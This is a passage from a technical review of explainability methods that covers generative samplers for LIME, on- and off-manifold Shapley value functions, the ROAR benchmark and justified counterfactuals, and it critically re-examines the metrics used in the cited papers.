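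The deletion score comes closer to measuring faithfulness. It is the average probability of the predicted class as pixels are zeroed in order of importance. Zeroed pixels resemble LIME's grey patches more than they resemble inpainting, so the test should have favoured LIME. LIME-G still scored better, which is good evidence that it ranks patches better. However, the score tests only the ranking, not whether the surrogate's outputs match the model's.

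Agarwal and Nguyen also found a plausible reason for LIME's instability. About a fifth of its half-grey samples were labelled as a jigsaw puzzle, a maze or a kind of mushroom. The probability of the original class was often near zero whichever patches were missing, which leaves the regression little to fit except noise. Nearly all samples then lie beyond the boundary, which is the opposite of the coverage failure discussed earlier. Inpainting can have the reverse effect. For some images, the inpainted samples all kept a high probability, and LIME-G varied more between seeds than LIME did. Most of the images on which LIME was steadier showed birds and medium-sized objects.

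### A better inpainting model

In *Inpainting Insights*, Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026) replaced DeepFill with LaMa, a newer inpainting model, and called the method LILI. They measured realism with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of a classifier's internal features for two sets of images and is lower when the sets are more similar. For five altered copies of each of 10,000 photographs, the FID from the originals was 6.7 for LILI, 30.5 for LIME and 56.5 for LIME-G.

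By this measure, LIME-G's samples were less realistic than plain LIME's, which seems to undermine the explanation for LIME-G's success in 2019. But Lindl and colleagues used a version of LIME that filled each patch with its own mean colour, the package's default, while Agarwal and Nguyen used one that filled patches with a uniform grey. LIME-G's advantage over the grey version may not extend to the default.

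The FID is also a flawed test of samplers because its reference images are the ones that the samplers altered, so a sampler that changed nothing would score zero, the best possible score. LaMa came close to this in an example from Lindl and colleagues. They masked three rose hips, but the mask left thin edges uncovered, and LaMa rebuilt the rose hips from those edges. The on/off code still recorded the rose hips as removed.

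Their remedy is to expand each mask by up to eight pixels. In the rose-hip example, this removed the fruit and sharply lowered the classifier's confidence. The expansion also makes the features less exact, because the mask now covers part of the neighbouring patches. If a patch is 40 pixels wide, an eight-pixel expansion from one side overwrites a fifth of it, although the patch is still coded as "on".

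Lindl and colleagues report better explanations with LILI than with LIME or LIME-G. They cropped each of 100 ImageNet images to the smallest rectangle containing the highlight, enlarged the crop, and gave better scores to small crops that the classifier still recognised. In a separate example, a photograph of a plaster, LILI ranked the plaster first, while LIME did not with any of eight fill colours. The crop test depends on the classifier's outputs, so it tests more than appearance, but it does not compare those outputs with the surrogate's.

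### POMELO changes the whole image

Inpainting can change only the patches that LIME happens to select. If hair covers ten patches, a random mask will rarely include all ten, and the remaining hair shows the inpainting model what colour to paint. Ademi, Noppel and Wressnegger (2026), in *POMELO*, therefore let the generator change the whole image. They ask three things of a sampler:

- Distribution alignment: if the input comes from the data distribution, so should the samples.
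- Diversity: the samples should vary in many directions and reach all nearby decision boundaries.
- Locality: the samples should stay close to the input.

The requirements conflict because diversity, the property closest to coverage, usually requires larger changes to the input. A sampler that returned the input unchanged would have perfect alignment and locality but no diversity.

POMELO's first sampler is a normalizing flow, a network made of invertible steps that converts images into normally distributed numbers and back. It converts the input into such numbers $z$, mixes them with random numbers $z^*$, and converts the mixture

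$$\tilde z = (1-\lambda) \odot z + \lambda \odot z^*$$

back into an image. Each component of $\lambda$ comes from a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.3, so on average the sample is halfway between the original and an unrelated random image. The second sampler is a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step. It turns the input into noise in a reversible way, then adds some randomness while removing the noise, so that the result differs from the original.

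Ademi and colleagues replace LIME's on/off list with a measure of how much each segment changed. For segment $i$, with original pixels $x_i$ and generated pixels $\tilde x_i$,

$$r_i = 1 - \frac{\lVert x_i - \tilde x_i \rVert_1}{\max_v \lVert x_i - v \rVert_1} .$$

A value of 1 means the segment is unchanged, and 0 means it changed as much as possible. The surrogate is a linear model of these values.

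This works for any generator but discards the direction of the change. Suppose darker hair raises a class's probability by 0.2 and lighter hair lowers it by 0.2. If changes of equal size occur equally often in both directions, the fitted slope for hair colour is zero, even though the model depends on it. The problem is smaller when the explained class already has a probability near 1, because nearly every relevant change then lowers that probability.

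Correlated features also still change together. Ademi and colleagues give the example of a dataset in which every blond person has blue eyes. The generator would change both hair and eyes, and POMELO would highlight both even if the classifier used only one. They consider this useful for finding spurious correlations and say that POMELO explains the classifier and the data distribution together. Someone who wants to explain only the classifier would count highlighting the unused feature as an error.

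### Results on hair colour

Ademi and colleagues tested POMELO on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity portraits. The classifier assigned each image to one of five hair classes (including "bald") with 91% accuracy. Most measures used 5,000 images of 64 by 64 pixels, and each explanation used 800 samples. They compared the two samplers with diffusion-based inpainting and four simple fills. They measured alignment by how far the samples lay from the training classes inside a network trained on CelebA.

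| Images | Distance score (lower means closer to the training data) |
|---|---|
| Normalizing flow | 398 |
| Unaltered validation images | 413 |
| Diffusion model | 415 |
| Inpainting | 418 |
| LIME, mean colour of each segment | 423 |
| LIME, blurred segments | 496 |
| LIME, grey segments | 611 |
| CIFAR-10, photographs of unrelated objects | 640 |
| LIME, black segments | 717 |

Images with segments filled in black scored further from the data than photographs of unrelated objects. The black fill also biased the classifier towards black hair, so the fill colour influenced the explanation. But LIME's default fill scored only ten points worse than real portraits, so by this measure a generator could improve on it only slightly. The flow's images scored lower than real ones, which might mean that its faces are unusually typical rather than unusually realistic.

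The diffusion sampler had the highest diversity, with an entropy of 1.48 over the predicted classes. If the entropy was computed with natural logarithms, the maximum for five classes is 1.61, so the samples for a portrait would have been spread almost evenly over the hair classes. That would be excellent coverage, but such samples may no longer be local.

Ademi and colleagues judged the explanations by their overlap with hair regions that people had marked, which measures plausibility. The generative samplers did better than LIME's simple fills, and the flow did best. Ademi and colleagues emphasize higher precision in the main text but contradict this in an appendix, where they report about equal precision and higher recall.

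Explanations were less stable with the generative samplers than with LIME's default, which fills segments with their mean colour. In five runs on each of 80 images, explanations based on mean colours varied about a tenth as much as those based on the flow, the diffusion model, inpainting, or grey or black segments. Generating 1,000 samples took about 5 seconds with the flow and 35 with the diffusion model, compared with 2 for the simple fills.

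Ademi and colleagues tested fidelity by removing or inserting pixels in order of importance, using five different replacements. Each sampler tended to do best when the test used its own kind of replacement, so they hesitate to draw firm conclusions and call for better metrics. LIME-G, in contrast, beat LIME in a test that zeroed pixels. The number of classes may explain the difference, because a half-grey photograph can easily be classified as a jigsaw puzzle, one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, but a hair-colour classifier has no such class.

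### Sentences written by a language model

For text, a language model can serve as the inpainting model. Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *LIME-LLM*, criticize an earlier method, LLiMe, for paraphrasing the whole sentence. A paraphrase may change vocabulary, syntax and tone together, so the regression cannot separate their effects. LIME-LLM first draws an on/off list, then keeps the "on" words verbatim and has Claude Sonnet 4.5 fill the gaps, producing exactly one sentence per list. Of the 20 sentences, half are meant to keep the predicted class and half to change it.

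A zero in the list can therefore mean that a word was replaced by a near-synonym or by its opposite, and the word's score depends on the mix of the two. Also, 20 samples provide only one sample per coefficient for a 20-word sentence, so the result depends heavily on the regression's penalty.

Mihaila and colleagues explained BERT classifiers on 50 sentences from each of three datasets. They report higher "local explanation fidelity", but they measured it as the AUC for finding the words that human annotators had marked as important, which is a measure of plausibility. They also tuned the prompts on examples with marked words, some of them marked by a language model.

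| AUC against human-marked words | SST-2 (sentiment) | CoLA (grammatical acceptability) |
|---|---|---|
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.598 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.665 | 0.540 |
| LLiMe | 0.439 | 0.391 |
| LIME, calculated from the reported gains | 0.51 | 0.25 |

LIME's result on CoLA is suspicious because it is worse than random scores, which would give 0.5. Reversing LIME's ranking would give about 0.75, well above LIME-LLM. All the CoLA test sentences were unacceptable, so LIME's scores may have been for the class "acceptable". Always explaining the same class would also account for LIME's 0.51 on SST-2, where half of the sentences are positive and half negative, because correct and reversed rankings would cancel out. Until someone rules this out, the reported gains of 34% and 135% over LIME are not good evidence for generated samples.

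### Realism, agreement with people and match to the model

The studies measured different outcomes, and only one compared a surrogate's output with the model's:

| Study | Realism of the samples | Stability or agreement with people | Match to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Botari and colleagues | Examples only | Single cases judged against expectations | Output error for one iris flower |
| Agarwal and Nguyen | Examples; removal of birds tested separately | Seeds; object localisation | Deletion and crop tests |
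| Lindl and colleagues | FID | Repeated runs | Crop test |
| Ademi and colleagues | Distance from training classes | Repeated runs; human-marked regions | Deletion and insertion, inconclusive |
| Mihaila and colleagues | Not among the main measures | Human-marked words | None |

The survey by Knab and colleagues criticises LIME research for this kind of inconsistency. They found no public code for half of the variants, and many papers compare a new variant only with standard LIME. Lindl and colleagues make a better comparison because they also include LIME-G, an earlier generative variant. Mihaila and colleagues do the same with LLiMe, another earlier generative variant.

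A more direct test would be to hold back some generated samples and measure how well each surrogate predicts the model's outputs on them. Every surrogate should be tested on the same samples, drawn from several generators, so that none is favored by its own sampler. Even a perfect score would not show which features the model uses. In the example of height and weight, a surrogate with slopes of 0.5 and 0.5 predicts the model's output correctly for every realistic patient. Showing that the model ignores height requires changing height while holding weight fixed, which means running the model on patients unlike any in the data.

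## What happens when generated inputs fall outside the data

Generated patients whose height and weight do not match can show which of the two a model uses, but the model's predictions for them may be close to arbitrary. A model can behave differently on an explainer's samples than on real data, so an explanation based on those samples can misdescribe the model's decisions in use. Several studies have measured how much such inputs distort explanations and tests of explanations, but researchers disagree about how much of the distortion counts as error.

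### Two ways to leave out a feature

SHAP scores a feature by comparing the model's output with and without it. It therefore needs a value function $v(S)$, which gives the model's expected output when only the features in the set $S$ are known. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold*, compare two versions:

$$v_{\text{off}}(S) = \mathbb{E}_{p(x')}\bigl[f(x_S, x'_{\bar S})\bigr], \qquad v_{\text{on}}(S) = \mathbb{E}_{p(x'\mid x_S)}\bigl[f(x')\bigr].$$

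Here $x_S$ holds the known values, and $x'_{\bar S}$ holds the remaining values, taken from another record $x'$. The off-manifold version draws that record from the whole dataset, so a three-year-old can get an adult's height. The on-manifold version draws it only from records that share the known values, so a three-year-old gets the height of another three-year-old. The standard implementation of SHAP is off-manifold. Many papers call the off-manifold version "interventional" or "marginal" and the on-manifold version "observational" or "conditional". Sarpong and Commey note that the two agree only when the features are independent.

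Frye and colleagues tested both versions on 10,000 synthetic records with 20 features each. In a normal record, all 20 features were noisy copies of one hidden value, either 0 or 1. In the 1% of records that were outliers, the first five features were copies of the opposite value. An isolation forest, a tree-based model for detecting outliers, separated the two groups with 100% accuracy. Since only the first five features make an outlier unusual, they counted an explanation as correct only if those five had the highest scores.

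A quarter of the off-manifold explanations were wrong at the lowest noise level, rising to two-thirds at a noise level of 0.15 (the standard deviation of each feature). The on-manifold error rate was far lower at every noise level. Frye and colleagues trace the off-manifold errors to spliced records, which combine values from two real ones. The forest often flagged these as outliers even when they contained none of the five unusual values.

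But the forest flagged them correctly, because spliced records of this kind are outliers. Suppose the record to be explained has five ones followed by fifteen zeros. Copying its seventh value, a zero, into a normal record of twenty ones makes that record an outlier, so feature 7 gets some of the credit. The table gives the Shapley values for an ideal detector that outputs 0 when all the values in a record are the same and 1 otherwise, ignoring noise and the few outliers among the other records.

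| Value function | Each of features 1–5 | Each of features 6–20 |
|---|---|---|
| Off-manifold | 0.10 | 0.033 |
| On-manifold | 0.15 | 0.017 |

Both versions rank the right features first, so splicing alone does not produce a wrong ranking. It cuts their lead from 9:1 to 3:1, and the real forest's uneven scores for spliced records presumably eliminated the remaining lead. An outlier detector is an extreme case because it is designed to react to unrealistic combinations. A credit model might react to them much less.

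Frye and colleagues generated the data for the on-manifold results themselves, so they could sample from the exact conditional distributions. For real data, where these distributions are unknown, they propose learning them with a generative model or training a network to predict the value function directly. Either approach adds estimation errors that were absent from the outlier test.

### Removing pixels and retraining

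Erasure metrics have a similar problem, because a fall in accuracy may come from lost information or from the network's inability to handle grey patches. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, separate these causes by retraining. Their test is called ROAR (RemOve And Retrain):

1. Use an explainer to rank the pixels of every training and test image.
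2. Replace a fixed share of the top-ranked pixels, from 10% to 90%, with the mean colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images. Repeat this five times and average.

The better the explainer, the further accuracy should fall. The new network has seen grey patches in training, so they no longer confuse it.

The network classified intact ImageNet photographs with 76.68% accuracy. After Hooker and colleagues removed a random 90% of the pixels, its accuracy fell to 0.5%, but a retrained network reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed for classification was therefore still in the images, but the original network could not use it. The result of any test that greys out large parts of an image without retraining depends on both this effect and the quality of the highlight.

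Without retraining, plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided BackProp all seemed to find important pixels. But after retraining, removing the pixels they ranked highest hurt accuracy less than removing random ones, on all three image datasets and at every level of removal. Removing the pixels ranked highest by SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine gradients from 15 noisy copies of the image, hurt accuracy far more than removing random ones.

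These results do not show that gradients misdescribe the original network. If that network recognises a bird by its beak and an explainer correctly highlights the beak, a new network trained on images with the beak removed can learn to use the tail. Accuracy then hardly falls, so the correct highlight gets a poor score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this problem and recommend testing several levels of removal, since accuracy should drop sharply once all the redundant features are gone.

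Hooker and colleagues' check on synthetic data shows how far retraining moves the test away from the original model. Only 4 of 16 features carried information about the label, and they deliberately ranked the 12 uninformative ones highest. Removing those 12 quickly reduced the accuracy of a least-squares model that was not retrained, but with retraining, accuracy held until they began removing the informative features. They take this as proof that retraining gives the right answer.

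However, all 16 features contained multiples of the same random noise. A least-squares model will almost always use the uninformative features to subtract that noise from the informative ones, which makes them suppressors, as described earlier. Because the original model did depend on them, the test without retraining correctly identified the features the model used, while ROAR correctly identified the features that were informative in the data.

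The shape of the removed area can also affect ROAR. In *Don't be fooled*, Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023) warn that a retrained network can predict the label from the location of the missing features. If an explainer always highlighted the left side of cats and the right side of dogs, the network could tell them apart by the position of the grey area. Accuracy would then stay high and the explainer would score poorly in ROAR, which may be one reason why gradients did worse than random removal. Jethani and colleagues instead train a single evaluation model on randomly masked inputs and use it for every explainer. This model can't learn any one explainer's masks, but it is still not the model being explained.

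*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that ROAR has a persistent bias related to the blurriness of the highlights. An experiment in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) is consistent with this. Smoothing alone brought one explainer's ROAR result level with those of two methods that produce smooth maps. A network can probably reconstruct scattered missing pixels from their neighbours but not a whole missing region.

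### Scores that depend on the random seed

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) argue in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* that the usual objection to masking is incomplete. They point out that when a single trained model's confidence falls after masking, the change to the input clearly caused the drop. Their concern is what determines the prediction on the masked input. People expect a feature importance score to reflect what the model learned from data, but on an input unlike its training data, the output depends heavily on the model's prior (what it tends to predict before the data influence it) and on the random seed.

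Their example is a BERT model trained to classify single words as positive or negative. Masking the only word always leaves the same input, a mask marker that never appeared in the sentiment training data. Suppose models from two training runs both give "superb" a 0.95 probability of being positive, but the first gives the marker 0.5 and the second 0.9. The importance of "superb" is then 0.45 in the first model and 0.05 in the second, although both learned the same thing about the word.

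Their remedy, Counterfactual Training, adds masked inputs to the training data. For each text in a batch, they add a copy that keeps a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens and has the same label. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by an average of only 0.7 percentage points across six datasets. In tests that removed random tokens, the retrained models were up to 22.9 points more accurate than standard ones, and the method of removal made almost no difference any more.

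The training also changed how the explainers compared. The table shows sufficiency on SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another. Sufficiency here is the drop in the predicted class's probability, in percentage points, when the model receives only the highlighted tokens.

| Source of highlights (lower is better) | Standard models | Models with Counterfactual Training |
|---|---|---|
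| Random search | −1.5 | 15.4 |
| Anchors | 11.9 | 31.0 |
| LIME | 20.0 | 27.1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 43.8 | 32.9 |

Anchors beat LIME on the standard models but lost to it on the models given Counterfactual Training. Random search, which tries many random highlights and keeps the one with the best score, found small sets of tokens on which the standard models were slightly more confident than on the whole text. On the best sets it found for the models given Counterfactual Training, confidence was 15 points lower than on the whole text. Hase and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar inputs make the metric easier to satisfy, because fragments that push the model's confidence to an extreme are easier to find.

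The two columns describe different models, so part of the change may be a real difference in how the models classify texts. For the same reason, the remedy doesn't help someone who has to explain a model already deployed.

Hase and colleagues also compared five ways of removing tokens from the inputs of standard models, using accuracy as a proxy for how familiar the altered texts were. The two best methods were replacing tokens with the mask marker and switching off attention to them. Averaging the predictions over likely replacement words from a language model was often more than 10 points worse. This doesn't show that realistic rewriting produces less familiar texts, because a replacement word can change the correct answer. If "dull" replaces "superb", the model should change its answer, but scoring against the original label counts that change as an error. Accuracy is a reasonable proxy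 for comparing mask markers with deletion, but not for judging an editor that substitutes new words.

### The case for off-manifold inputs

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that off-manifold value functions are the right ones. Their main example is a model $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$, which ignores $x_2$. Both features are binary, with each value equally common, and in the data $x_1$ always equals $x_2$. The table explains the output for the input (1, 1).

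| | Off-manifold | On-manifold |
|---|---|---|
| Expected output, no feature known | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Expected output, only $x_1 = 1$ known | 1 | 1 |
| Expected output, only $x_2 = 1$ known | 0.5 | 1 |
| Output, both known | 1 | 1 |
| Score of $x_1$ | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Score of $x_2$ | 0 | 0.25 |

The on-manifold version gives the unused feature half of the credit, because knowing $x_2$ reveals $x_1$. The off-manifold version gives it none.

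Janzing and colleagues base their general argument on causation. A program's inputs cause its output, whatever the causal relations in the world. The effect of an input is therefore what happens to the output when someone sets that input to a value and leaves the others alone. Setting an input, unlike observing it, gives no information about the others, so they keep their usual joint distribution, exactly as in the off-manifold value function.

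Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the on-manifold expectation and used the off-manifold one as an approximation that is easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues argue that SHAP should have been defined with the off-manifold expectation, and that attempts to improve it by estimating the conditional distribution more accurately therefore make it worse.

The main question is whether two models that agree on all real data should get the same explanation. In the example, $f = x_1$ and $f = x_2$ return the same output for every record. On-manifold values are the same for both models, and Frye and colleagues count this as an advantage because the models make the same decisions. But the only way to tell which feature a model uses is to test it on (1, 0) or (0, 1), and neither input occurs in the data. Which feature a model uses matters if the correlation later stops holding, or if an applicant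 changes one feature without the other.

On-manifold scores can have the wrong sign for someone considering a change. Frye and colleagues describe data in which severe illness and intensive treatment go together, and treatment slightly lowers mortality at each level of severity. They use this example to show that off-manifold scores, aggregated over the data, can be negative for a feature that helps the model predict. The example is equally good evidence against on-manifold scores. Suppose half of the patients are severely ill, 90% of patients are either severely ill and treated or mildly ill and untreated, and the model predicts the following risks of death.

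| | Untreated | Treated |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Severe | 0.60 | 0.50 |

For a severely ill, treated patient, the off-manifold score of treatment is −0.04 and the on-manifold score is +0.07. The model predicts a lower risk with treatment in both rows, so the negative score describes its response correctly. The on-manifold score is positive because treated patients tend to be severely ill.

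### When credit for unused features is useful

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that the choice between off-manifold and on-manifold values depends on what the explanation is for. They recommend off-manifold values for explaining a particular model, which they consider the goal of most applications, and on-manifold values for learning about the world from a model.

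Their example of explaining a model concerns loans. They trained a logistic regression on LendingClub data to predict default, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, and set up to ten of them to the average, one after another. The predicted log-odds of default fell much further with the off-manifold ranking. But for a model that is linear in its features, the off-manifold score is

$$\phi_i = \beta_i (x_i - \mu_i),$$

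where $\beta_i$ is the coefficient and $\mu_i$ the feature's mean. This is exactly how much the log-odds fall when the feature moves to its mean, so no other ranking could have done better. The experiment illustrates what off-manifold scores mean but does not test them independently.

The other example uses the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients. Chen and colleagues simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of the genes and fitted a lasso regression, which tends to select one gene from a correlated group and leave out the rest. On-manifold scores found more of the 40 genes because they assigned importance to genes that the regression had left out. A biologist choosing genes for further experiments would want those genes on the list. However, fitting an elastic net, a regression that spreads weight over correlated genes, and using off-manifold scores gave similar results. This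 approach took seconds, while estimating the on-manifold scores took six hours.

Crediting a feature the model does not use can also reveal that other features act as proxies for it. Chen and colleagues predicted mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Body mass index was not in the model, but it still got an on-manifold score because it correlates with the features that were. If the omitted feature were ethnicity, such a score would be a sign that the model might depend on it indirectly. Chen and colleagues note that a simple correlation analysis can also find such proxies.

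An experiment by Frye and colleagues supports this distinction. They predicted whether people had taken LSD from their use of ten other drugs, training a separate random forest for each of the 1,024 possible sets of features. The average gain in accuracy from adding each feature matched its on-manifold score for the single forest that used all ten. The on-manifold scores thus measured how informative each feature was about the outcome, rather than how that forest used it.

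*Epistemic values in feature importance methods* (2021) objects that being "true to the model" separates the model from the setting where people use it, making its effects on real populations harder to assess. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the choice of value function as a source of controversy.

Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, propose a compromise called ManifoldShap. It sets the known features as Janzing and colleagues recommend, but averages only over the resulting inputs that fall inside a region $\mathcal{Z}$, for example the data manifold:

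$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S),\; X \in \mathcal{Z}\bigr].$$

The notation $do$ means that someone sets the features rather than merely observing them. In practice, a classifier trained to recognise realistic inputs determines what belongs to $\mathcal{Z}$.

The example with two binary features shows when ManifoldShap helps. If the features match in 95% of the records and $\mathcal{Z}$ includes the rare mismatches, ManifoldShap gives the unused feature a score of 0, while the on-manifold version gives it 0.225. If the features always match and $\mathcal{Z}$ contains only the inputs that occur, both methods give it 0.25. The result depends on where the classifier sets the edge of the manifold, and no method of this kind can separate perfectly correlated features without using inputs outside it.

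Janzing and colleagues have the better argument when faithfulness concerns what the model computed, as it does here. Random splices can still be poor queries, because a splice often changes many features at once and can end up far from any real record, where a neural network's output may be erratic. Moving one feature a short distance also breaks correlations, but less severely.

### Flips that no training data support

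Counterfactuals can also fall outside the data, even when they flip the prediction. In *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019) studied small regions where a model predicts the other class although no training example of that class is nearby. An applicant who followed a counterfactual in such a region would end up with a profile unlike those the model was trained on.

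They call a counterfactual justified if a path connects it to a correctly classified training example of its new class without crossing a decision boundary. To check this for a black box, they draw many samples around the input and link those of the new class that lie close together. A counterfactual passes if a chain of these links connects it to a training example. The results in the table are for random forests unless stated otherwise. The last column covers only inputs for which at least a quarter of the nearby counterfactuals were unjustified.

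| Dataset | Inputs with any unjustified flips nearby | Average share of nearby flips that were unjustified | Growing-spheres counterfactuals that were justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 41% | 0.05% | 63% |
| Half-moons | 37% | 7.0% | 67% |
| Boston housing | 63% | 16.0% | 84% |
| Boston housing, support vector machine | 29% | 6.1% | 93% |
| Recidivism | 81% | 26.6% | 94% |

The first column overstates the danger because it counts an input even if only one sample is unjustified. On the recidivism data, which had the most pockets, 94% of the counterfactuals from growing spheres and 98% of those from LORE were justified even for the riskiest inputs. The lowest figure, 63%, comes from Iris and is probably based on very few cases. The average risk there was 0.05% with a standard deviation of 0.04, so hardly any inputs could have had a risk above 25%.

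A justified counterfactual can still be absurd. Laugel and colleagues note that logistic regression never produces unjustified counterfactuals, because each predicted class occupies a single connected region. Under such a model, even a counterfactual applicant with a negative income would count as justified. An unjustified counterfactual, meanwhile, still describes the model accurately, since an applicant who landed in the pocket would get the loan. Whether it is a good explanation depends on the same choice between describing the model and describing the data.

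### Adversarial flips and the generator's idea of realism

An adversarial example is an input changed in a way so small or so odd that a person would not expect the prediction to change, but it does. A search for the nearest counterfactual can easily return one. Laugel and colleagues mention ongoing experiments which suggest that adversarial examples are justified in their sense, so the path test may not catch them.

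In *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals* (2023), Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues show how much a counterfactual depends on the method that generates it. They trained a simple classifier of handwritten digits to over 90% accuracy, then used three generators to change an image of a nine so that the classifier would label it a seven. The method by Wachter and colleagues, which minimises the change, returned an image almost indistinguishable from the original nine. A method that looks for confident predictions returned what looked like an adversarial example. REVISE, which searches among the images a variational autoencoder can produce, returned a plausible seven. The classifier gave all three a very high probability of being a seven.

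The flip rate does not distinguish between these images. The REVISE image looks best, but that may be due more to the autoencoder than to the classifier. If the classifier had learned to recognise sevens by a few stray pixels, an autoencoder trained on real digits would tend to hide this. The same mechanism lets a generator change correlated features together, as POMELO does with hair and eye colour.

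Altmeyer and colleagues therefore measure two distances for a counterfactual $x'$, both with the formula

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \operatorname{dist}(x', x_i).$$

The $x_i$ are training examples of the target class for implausibility, and images generated from the classifier for unfaithfulness. Each generated image starts as random noise, which is repeatedly adjusted, with some added randomness, to raise the classifier's score for that class. "Faithful" here means consistent with what the classifier has learned about the class, which is narrower than the usual meaning.

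Altmeyer and colleagues' generator, ECCCo, needs no autoencoder. It searches for an input that changes the classifier's prediction, gets a high raw score from the classifier, and leaves few other classes plausible, judging by the classifier's results on separate calibration data. The generated inputs should be only as realistic as what the classifier has learned allows. Altmeyer and colleagues report state-of-the-art performance for models whose gradients are available.

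However, average distance is a crude measure of realism. If many sevens all lie at a distance of 1 from one another, a real seven has an average distance of almost 1, while a blurred average of them all has an average distance of about 0.71, so the blur would count as more plausible than any real seven. The samples may also look like noise, because the classifier was not trained to generate images. A counterfactual that resembles them would show how little the classifier has learned about sevens, but it would not help a user who wants to know what to change.

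Adversarial flips are especially harmful to tests of highlights because they can succeed at almost any position, as in the word-embedding search by Ge and colleagues.

### Checks and what they miss

The most common check rejects altered inputs that are improbable under an estimate of the data's distribution, as in the likelihood threshold that Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh applied to edited text. It catches garbled inputs but can accept unnaturally bland ones. For 100 independent, normally distributed features, the point where every feature equals its mean has the highest density, about $e^{50}$ times that of a typical record. Yet hardly any real records resemble this point, because they lie about ten standard deviations away from it. A threshold that only rejects low densities would accept it, but an upper limit on the density, set from real records, would reject it.

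A density threshold does not depend on the model, so an adversarial example that is nearly identical to a real image can pass easily. Making small random changes to a counterfactual provides a partial test. A flip in the prediction that disappears under these changes was probably fragile, but one that persists may still be adversarial.

Repeating a test with several generators shows whether the result depends on one of them. The three sevens would have revealed such a dependence. Agreement between generators is weaker evidence than disagreement, especially if they learned from the same data. If two features are perfectly correlated in that data, tests with realistic generators will all credit both features, even if the model ignores one. Including at least one generator that deliberately breaks correlations would expose this, although its inputs would be less realistic.

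Random highlights show how much of an effect comes from altering the input at all. Without this baseline, the fall in accuracy from 76.68% to 0.5% would have looked like excellent evidence for any explainer. A single random highlight is easy to beat, but choosing the best of many can make the baseline very hard to beat. In the experiments by Hase and colleagues, random search did better than LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons, though it had the advantage of choosing highlights by the same metric used to score them.

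Random pixels also differ from most highlights in shape, and scattered gaps may confuse a model more or less than one large gap does. Hooker and colleagues therefore added another baseline, an edge detector, which produces structured highlights without using the model. A closer match would be a highlight that the same explainer produced for a different input, applied unchanged to the input being tested. It has a typical size and shape but no specific connection to the prediction, so if the correct highlight does better, size and shape are less likely to be the reason.
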